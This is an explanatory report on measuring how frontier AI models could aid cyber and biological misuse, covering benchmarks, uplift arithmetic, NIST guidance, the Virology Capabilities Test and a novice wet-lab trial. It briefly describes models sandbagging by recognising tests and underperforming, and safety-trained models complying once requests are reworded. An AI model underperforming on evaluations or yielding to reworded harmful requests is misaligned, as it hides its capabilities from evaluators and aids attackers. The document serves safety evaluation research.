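# Measuring how frontier AI capabilities could be abused: evidence beyond benchmark scores

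## What a benchmark score says about misuse

Misuse evaluation measures how much advanced AI models could help people cause serious harm on purpose. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, test them before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own tests. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method that researchers use to compare models. The result is normally a single number, the share of tasks a model gets right.

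The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions several common benchmarks in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its report on how member companies test their models. LAB-Bench consists of practical biology research tasks. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests knowledge that a malicious actor might want in biology, chemistry or computer security. Cyber evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text.

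A score on such a test can be used to predict how a model will do on more tasks of the same kind. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test set, it will probably get about 60% of further questions from that set right. But attackers do not draw their tasks from a test set, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. The score can also understate a model's ability, since refusals count as wrong answers, or overstate it if the model saw the test questions during training.

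### From a score to an attack

A question about misuse involves more than a benchmark does: an actor, a harmful outcome, the steps that lead from one to the other, and the tools the actor already has. A threat model describes who might cause a given harm, by what steps and with what resources. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, calls this a threat profile. One capability can belong to several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state, for example, would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests starting with three non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little funding or training. Evaluators can then compare them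 by expertise, time, access to materials and skill in using AI models.

Most threat models contain at least one bottleneck, a step that stops most would-be attackers. In biology, the usual example is laboratory skill among novices. If a model helps with that step, evaluators want to know its uplift, which is how much access to the model increases a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers estimate uplift by giving the model to some participants in a trial and withholding it from others. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it. It depends on uplift, how many people would try, and how much damage a success would do.

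Evaluators can't test most of these harms directly for legal, safety and ethical reasons. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as harmful ones, such as making a safe biological agent instead of a dangerous one. They also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A test with little elicitation may miss most of what a determined user would find.

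Refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits are safeguards meant to keep users from misusing a model's capabilities. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, also covers the filtering of training data, which limits what the model learns. Capability and safeguards need separate tests because a well-guarded model may still be very capable, and its safeguards can fail. NIST notes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer refusals purely for testing.

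### The same gain for two different users

Suppose that a harmful plan needs four independent steps, A to D, so the chance of completing the plan is the product of the chances of completing each step. A new model raises the chance of completing step A from 10% to 90%. The numbers below are invented, only to show the arithmetic for a novice and for a practised group.

| Actor | Step A | Step B | Step C | Step D | Whole plan |
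|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, without the model | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Novice, with the model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Group, without the model | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 7% |
| Group, with the model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |

A benchmark of step A would show the same 80-point gain for both the novice and the group. The model also multiplies each one's overall chance of success by nine. But the novice's chance rises from one in a thousand to nine in a thousand, while the group's rises from about one in fourteen to about two in three. The added risk equals the 80 points multiplied by the chance of completing the rest of the plan, which is 1% for the novice and 73% for the group.

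A novice gains less than a practised group, but there are presumably far more novices. About 73 novices who each try once gain as much, in expected successes, as one group. Few novices want to do harm, though, and no benchmark measures how many novices and groups there are or how many novices want to do harm.

The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the 90%. If the group already has a member who completes step A 90% of the time, the model adds nothing. If a model that anyone can download already raises the success rate on step A to 80%, the new release raises the group's overall chance of success only from 58% to 66%.

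Real steps are rarely independent. People who are good at one step tend to be good at the next, so multiplying averages gives too low a figure. If half of a population can do each of two steps, independence implies that 25% can do both, but the figure is 50% if the same half can do each. The table's figures are also for one attempt per step. Ten independent attempts turn a 10% chance of success into 65%, provided that the attacker can recognise a failure and is able to try again. Trying again is often practical with software, but a failed laboratory procedure may take weeks and use up scarce material.

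Even if the steps are not independent, the chance of completing the whole plan cannot exceed the chance of completing its hardest step. The novice still has a 10% chance of completing step B, so no improvement in step A can raise the chance of completing the plan above 10%. Much of the practical testing of frontier models relies on this reasoning.

### Risk compared with what?

NIST limits its guidelines to marginal risk. Harming public safety usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may need physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or legally controlled materials. Existing tools may also serve an attacker better than the model does.

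For each threat profile, NIST asks developers to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and to compare the model with the alternatives the actor already has, including other AI models. Developers ask whether the new model would make the activity cheaper, more frequent, larger in scale or more effective. The estimate also covers how many people might try, their motives, the physical barriers in their way and the state of society's defences. NIST then asks developers to repeat the assessment with safeguards in place, and to consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the real world, where attackers may keep learning how to misuse the model.

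The public record shows no final version of these guidelines. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for them, released the second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the accompanying notice, lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology regulation, showed no later step.

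The marginal approach guards against the common error of blaming a model for information that any library holds, but its weakness is that the result depends on the baseline. If ten releases in a row each raise step A by eight points, each adds little to its predecessor, but together they move it from 10% to 90%. A developer who compares each release only with the latest rival model can find the marginal risk tolerable all ten times. Comparing with a fixed baseline, such as textbooks and a search engine, would reveal the accumulated change, but it would also attribute to the tenth release some risk that would exist without it. NIST tells developers to update their estimates as the surroundings change, but this helps only if someone tracks the total. The previous model seems the right comparison for deciding whether to release the next one, while the fixed baseline is more useful to a government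 deciding how much to spend on defences. Readers therefore need to know which baseline the evaluators used in order to interpret an uplift figure.

### Three ways to assess a model

Developers cannot estimate every quantity in a threat model for every release. The Frontier Model Forum groups their assessments into three kinds, which differ in the resources they require and how much they rely on assumptions.

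A relative capability assessment compares a new model with older ones, mostly on benchmarks. It can support the argument that the new model is weaker than one its developer has already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one made safe by safeguards and will have the same safeguards. Such tests are quick and largely automatic. The conclusion can be no more reliable than the earlier judgement of the older model, and it fails when the new model has a new kind of capability. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a model that can newly handle a type of input useful in laboratory work may deserve a full assessment even if its general scores lag behind the frontier.

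In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test whether the model removes a particular obstacle that experts regard as decisive. They may use specialist question sets, red teaming (testing in which experts play the part of an attacker) or small controlled trials. If the obstacle remains, the whole plan stays improbable, because a plan is no more likely to succeed than its hardest step. This kind of assessment costs more because subject experts must choose the obstacle, write the tasks and supply human scores for comparison. Developers often infer that the obstacle remains if novices using the model do much worse than experts on the key tasks. That inference assumes that sub-expert skill is harmless and that every route to the harm must pass the chosen obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way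 that nobody tested. An attacker may also combine two models, neither of which removes the obstacle alone.

Threat simulation comes closest to measuring misuse directly. Evaluators have people, or the model alone, attempt a large part of a threat scenario from beginning to end, with proxy tasks in place of the dangerous ones. In a biological study, novices might attempt a core sequence of laboratory work with and without the model. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which step is the bottleneck, and they can use the difference in success rates to inform an estimate of risk. But these studies are very expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could run one for every model. It suggests that developers occasionally study the general level of risk and apply the results to similar models.

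Simulations may also overstate success rates, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and supplies, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A null result may only mean that a trial had too few participants. For example, the novice's chance of success in the table rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. By the usual formulas, a trial would need well over a thousand people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Researchers study bottlenecks and single steps partly because whole plans so rarely succeed.

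In practice, evaluators use the three kinds in a rough sequence. Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. A comparison with older models is often enough to show that a weak model falls below the threshold. If the comparison doesn't show this, evaluators look for remaining bottlenecks. If they find none, a simulation can help them estimate the risk and judge whether the proposed safeguards are adequate.

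### What a failed test can prove

All of these methods treat a model as safe because it failed to do something. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that such failures prove much less than developers need. They argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not elicit it, and no principled method exists for telling when elicitation has reached its limit. Further training or better tools may turn the failure into a success, and so may examples in the prompt, which can teach a model a missing skill without retraining.

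Their main illustration is old by the field's standards, but the jump is large enough that it is still worth knowing. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error). A later effort called Project Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, without retraining it. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

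The argument is weaker for misuse than in general, and Barnett and Thiergart concede the main reason. Misuse requires a human user, so evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model. An ability that no one can elicit is no use to an attacker, though it could still matter if the danger came from a model acting on its own, which is the case that worries Barnett and Thiergart most. For misuse, evaluators therefore need to bound only what attackers can achieve, and in principle they can do this by being better at elicitation than the attackers are. It helps that they can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, and can train it further on the dangerous skill.

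Those advantages probably suffice against amateurs but may not against a state with its own specialists. They disappear almost entirely if the model's parameters have been stolen, or if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters. They also shrink over time, because outside users keep finding better techniques after release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers allow for this by adding a buffer to their results or by treating them as valid for a limited period. A developer who controls access can test again and tighten the safeguards, but the new safeguards will not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

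The concession may also go slightly too far. Barnett and Thiergart discuss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a danger from misaligned autonomous systems, but it would undermine a misuse test just as much. If a model recognised the test and underperformed, a later user could elicit more capability from it than the evaluators did.

The lower bound also needs careful interpretation. A pass proves ability only on the task that evaluators set, and NIST warns that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests fail to confirm. A lower bound on capability is also not a lower bound on risk. In the table, the novice's model completes step A nine times in ten, but the novice still fails at the plan more than 99% of the time.

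The argument therefore shows that failed tests cannot prove a model is incapable. But release decisions rest on probabilities, and failed tests do change those, especially when the task is far easier than the attack. NIST includes such tests in its list of methods. For example, an evaluator can ask a model to spot a security flaw in a short snippet of code, which is much simpler than finding one in realistic software. If the model fails even after the evaluator has tried hard to get it to succeed, it is unlikely to manage the harder task. The Naptime result shows how much that effort matters, since an evaluator who had stopped at 5% would have badly underrated a model that could exploit 71% of the same flaws at the first attempt.

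### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks work well for easy tests with clear answers, and they need no volunteers or laboratory. A developer can run the same questions on successive versions of a model during training, vary the wording to see whether the result holds, and compare the scores with those of earlier models. An expert red team costs far more to assemble and will not behave exactly the same way twice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on a separate set of draft practices, NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short.

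Benchmark scores are most useful for assessing misuse as a filter. NIST's misuse guidelines recommend starting with inexpensive tests that could show a dangerous capability is absent, and paying for more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. At the filtering stage, a false alarm costs money, but missing a dangerous capability is much worse. Developers may therefore send more models to the expensive tests than need them, and some decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger closer testing, even if the model seems far from any threshold. Most models are not at the frontier. If a model scores well below one that has been widely used without safeguards and without apparent harm, and the evaluators tested both in the same way, a wet-lab trial would add very little.

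Benchmark scores stop working as a filter for the most capable models. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them (saturation), and a new model may be much more capable than its predecessor but score almost the same. A model that leads the field also can't be judged safe by comparison with a stronger model already judged safe, because there isn't one. Its developer has to explain what the score means for an actual attacker, and technical guidance on benchmarks gives limited help with this. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

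## The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well people and models answer questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. Troubleshooting is a plausible bottleneck for novices because textbooks help only a little with it.

The original test has 322 questions, some with images, on topics such as virus isolation, genetic manipulation and tissue culture. SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which serve legitimate research but could also help an attacker. It left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the open-weight model developer Reflection AI describes its own testing, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions cover fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. Tacit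 knowledge is the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a question with four statements and once in 1,024 on a question with ten.

This rule makes scores look low. If an expert has a 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly, and the judgements are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). On the same assumptions, a score of 55% requires just over 90% accuracy on each statement. The gap between 22% and 55% is real, but a virologist who scores 22% may still judge most of the statements correctly.

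SecureBio took its human baseline from about three dozen experts, who each answered part of the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Virologists in a real laboratory can ask their colleagues, so the baseline probably understates what a research group knows.

### The scores so far

The best-known figures appeared in May 2026 in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Experts averaged 22%, novices helped by models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novice figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers published that February. "In silico" means done on a computer.

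SecureBio's own results for models are slightly lower than the 55% to 61% in the press report, which does not name the models or the version of the test. Some of the runs in the press report may have omitted the image questions, as Reflection AI's did. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full set, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The model refused no questions and scored 52.0%, which was the highest result SecureBio had recorded and better than that of every expert who had taken the test.

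SecureBio released a revised version, VCT-V2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on those 107 questions, three times each. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, tied for third with 52%.

| Who answered | Questions | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no AI | Portions of the original test | 22% | Hindustan Times |
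| Novices, internet only | 60 questions | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 60 questions | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pre-release GPT-5.5 alone | All 322 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| "Latest models" alone, May 2026 | Not given | 55–61% | Hindustan Times |
| Experts, no AI | VCT-V2, text only | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 alone | VCT-V2, text only | 56.4% | Reflection AI |

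The rows for different versions are not strictly comparable, but the best open-weight models now score more than twice as high as experts on the text questions.

### Why novices scored below the models

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology took the written tests, including the VCT. They alternated between two conditions from task to task, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, took the coding tasks, each person working in only one condition.

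In one condition, participants could use the internet but not language models, and they had to avoid search engines' AI summaries. In the other, they could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question. The platform logged every call to a model. Participants could have secretly used models elsewhere, but most of those taking the written tests were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort.

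On the VCT, access to models raised the novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%. The low score without models also suggests that the answers are hard to look up, since those novices had a search engine and plenty of time. Novices with models also scored higher than the experts, who got 22.2%, but this result is much weaker. Two people worked on each of 60 questions, giving about 120 answers. If half of those came from each condition, the standard error on 27.7% is about six points, which is larger than the 5.5-point lead over the experts. The novices also had at least three times as long per question as the experts.

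Across all eight sets, novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Part of the gap between the novices' 28% and the models' 55% to 61% exists because the novices used models from 2025, while the higher scores come from models available in spring 2026. But there is also a gap when the models are of the same generation. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, another SecureBio test, novices with models scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, they scored 42.2% and 60.5%. This comparison slightly favors the models because it uses the best one on each test, whereas novices had to choose among several without knowing which was best.

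Participants often chose badly among the models' answers. About half expressed uncertainty when models gave them different answers, and 83% tried to check what a model had told them. A novice who cannot judge the subject may replace a right answer with a wrong one after checking it, although checking is sensible in general. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The scoring rule magnifies such mistakes because one wrong statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model gets half of the questions entirely right, and the novice changes one statement in a third of its answers. The score falls from 50% to about 33%, unless some of the changes correct wrong answers.

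The gap did not appear on every test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of particular concern, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 41.1% for the average model alone and 10.4% for novices without models. On the biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of those questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

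The coding tasks varied even more. Access to models raised the average score on one DNA-design task from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another task both groups scored zero. In a long virology design exercise, the group without models scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. All participants received the central scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having models, since no one had to find the right literature. The instructions also left out a section that the scoring assumed, so the exercise is poor evidence for or against a benefit from models.

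### What a high score can show

The VCT results support the claim that one knowledge bottleneck is weakening. Someone with a failed experiment and no virologist to ask can now get an answer from a model that is more often right than an expert's on questions like these. The multiple-response format does not seem to explain the models' advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a separate set of open-ended troubleshooting questions on which the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%. The institute also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet.

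The test cannshow that anyone could do the work by hand. Each question describes the problem clearly and offers a list of statements to judge. In a laboratory, a person has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter, and then carry out the remedy. Results from hands-on studies are mixed. The UK institute reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, found no gain on its main outcome.

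Even planning on paper is harder for novices than the models' scores suggest. Reflection AI gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Both models score above 50% on the text questions of VCT-V2. One expert graded the plans against 14 criteria, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

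Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot support that conclusion. No group worked without a model, so the trial did not measure uplift. One high score among ten people is also compatible with a true rate of high scores anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A misuse assessment is largely about people like the participant who scored 56, even though it would be reasonable to treat that participant as an outlier for most other purposes.

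Outside experts have raised two main objections to reading much into results like the VCT's. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in a Hindustan Times article that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of cold war bioweapons programmes, pointed out that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. The Scale AI study offers some support for her point. When novices with models said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, though novices without models did worse, at about 35%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which reviews eight developers' tests, adds that even benchmarks designed around practical laboratory skills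 miss many real-world complications.

SecureBio concedes much of this in its published work and responds mainly with further tests. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* separates expert-level knowledge from laboratory and computational skill, and introduces ABC-Bench, a benchmark of practical tasks, to measure the skills. Several SecureBio staff also co-wrote the Scale AI study, which tested people using models and so partly meets Ouagrham-Gormley's objection. Neither ABC-Bench nor the Scale AI study answers Imperiale, because all the work in both takes place on a computer.

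Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and found that the models tended to discuss risky topics in general terms and withhold practical detail. They judged that this probably limits how much the models help novices, but that the models could still assist experienced people, who can supply the detail themselves. An experienced group also has the hands-on skills that the VCT cannot test. For such a group, however, the relevant comparison is between the model and the group's own specialists, and the VCT's average over experts who each worked alone for half an hour is a rough substitute.

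### When a question stops being informative

The VCT was hard for models when SecureBio built it, and they have since passed its human baseline. To tell whether a test can still measure progress, researchers have to look at individual questions. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives the chance that a test-taker answers a particular question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

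P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The symbol a is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The units have no meaning outside the scale, and researchers estimate a, b and θ together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

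With a = 1, a question two units below a model's ability gives P = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. For a question four units below, P is 98%. Now suppose that a new model is better by one unit:

| Question's difficulty | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the old model's ability | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Two units below | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Four units below | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

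The same improvement is obvious on the hardest of these questions but almost invisible on the easiest. When a = 1, the theory measures a question's information as P(1 − P). By this measure, a question at the model's level provides about as much information as 14 questions that are four units easier. A benchmark consisting mostly of such easy questions is saturated. Questions far above a model's ability are just as uninformative, because both models fail them.

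Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied this method in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 paper for the research institute RAND, to examine what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. Many of the tasks no longer distinguished between models. Those that still did were difficult, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

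An average score can hide gains of that kind. If every model solves the same 80% of a benchmark's questions, and a new model raises success on the remaining fifth from 20% to 70%, the total rises only from 84% to 94%. That looks like a modest improvement, although the new model correctly answers most of the questions its predecessor got wrong.

The VCT may not be informative about differences between the best models, even though they still miss nearly half of the questions and the test seems far from saturated. If half of the questions are four units below a model's ability and half are four units above, the model scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 52%. If all the questions are at the first model's level, it still scores 50%, but the better model scores 73%. Only results for individual questions can show which case applies to the first model.

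This affects how developers can use the scores. Reflection AI rated Beam's contribution to biological risk as limited partly because its knowledge scores were close to those of other open-weight models. On the text questions of VCT-V2, the top six models scored within about six points of each other, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the top five were within one point. The models may be almost equally capable, or the questions that distinguish them may be too few to change the total scores much.

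## The 2025 wet-lab trial with novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. That summer Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to measure how much such models helped them. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. No larger public trial has tested whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology.

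### Eight weeks at the bench

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. To take part, people could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were better prepared than most of the public. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and were paid by the hour.

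The group with models could use everything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including models that came out during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests. For the other group, the researchers blocked language models on the laptops and the network. Both groups could read online forums but could not ask anyone for help.

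The trial used five harmless tasks to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting, growing human cells (cell culture), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing cell culture, cloning and virus production, which they called the core sequence.

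Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. The main analysis included all 153 people, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the registration and blinding would have made it hard for a funder to influence the outcome.

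Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any single task either, although success rates were higher with models on four of the five, all except cloning. The gap was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also succeeded there about six days sooner.

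The cell-culture gap narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it checks only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That result is weaker evidence than the main analysis because people were randomly assigned before their attendance was known, so the groups that remained may not have been comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

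### Three ways to express uplift

Let p₁ be the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without them. Researchers can report uplift as the difference p₁ − p₀, the ratio p₁/p₀, or the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with models divided by the odds without them. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.

| Measure | Formula | Core sequence | Cell culture |
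|---|---|---|---|
| Success with models | p₁ | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Success without models | p₀ | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | −1.4 points | +13.6 points |
| Ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 0.78 | 1.79 |

For the core sequence, the odds of success are 4 to 73 with models and 5 to 71 without. The ratio of success rates and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, as it is here, but they differ more when success is common. The odds ratio of 1.79 for cell culture can easily be misread as meaning that 79% more people succeeded, when the true figure is 25%.

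The difference in success rates is the most useful measure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio leaves out the starting point. In the invented four-step plan, the chances of the novice and the practised group both rose ninefold from different starting points. Ratios also have a ceiling on easy tasks. If every participant with a model had succeeded at cell culture, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Odds ratios are common in uplift studies because they have no such ceiling and suit many statistical models.

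### What the trial could have missed

"No significant effect" means that results like these would not be surprising if the models made no difference, but in this trial they would not be very surprising if the models made a large difference either. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If six participants with models had finished instead of four, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the direction of the result would have changed.

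The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ reflects how strict the significance test is, and z₂ reflects the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If models double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 317 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 320. The one-sided test that the researchers chose would need about 250 per group, but their groups had 77 and 76 people.

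The researchers calculated after the trial that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates. Pilot work suggested that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that large with 90% power. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%.

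The trial does count against those predictions. A result of 4 in 77 would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence that few novices with mid-2025 models could finish this sequence in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether the models somewhat raised a low success rate, and even a small increase could matter if many people tried.

### Progress short of success

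After the trial, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to look for effects that they could not detect from a count of nine successes. Such a model combines starting assumptions with the data to give a probability for each possible effect size. This one pooled all five tasks, assuming that the effects of AI help are similar but not identical across tasks, and allowed for differences in skill between participants.

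For a typical task of this kind, the Bayesian model estimated the ratio at 1.42, with a 95% chance that it lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The main analysis happens to have the same upper limit of 2.62, but for completing the whole sequence rather than a single typical task.

The trial as a whole is probably best read as showing a modest benefit, but the estimate needs some caution. The researchers chose this analysis after low success rates made the planned one uninformative, though similar statistical models gave similar pooled results. Cell culture produced many more successes than the harder tasks, so it probably influences the estimate strongly. An average over five tasks is also of limited use if one hard task stops nearly everyone.

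The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people with models than without completed 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently. Both counts look more decisive than they are, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can show up at every later step. The researchers estimated the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The trial ended after eight weeks, and an attacker with more time might turn that kind of lead into a success.

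Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost confidence that the models were helping, while people without them grew more confident that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Where the cloning attempts failed

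Few people succeeded at cloning. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the researchers recorded 56 as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 produced the required DNA. This suggests that most participants had a sound plan and failed mainly because they lacked the bench skills to carry it out. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, offered another explanation, telling Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

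Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026. They used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and concentrated on the planning part of the task, in which participants had to choose a combination of DNA pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This part is done entirely on a computer, so a model ought to be useful.

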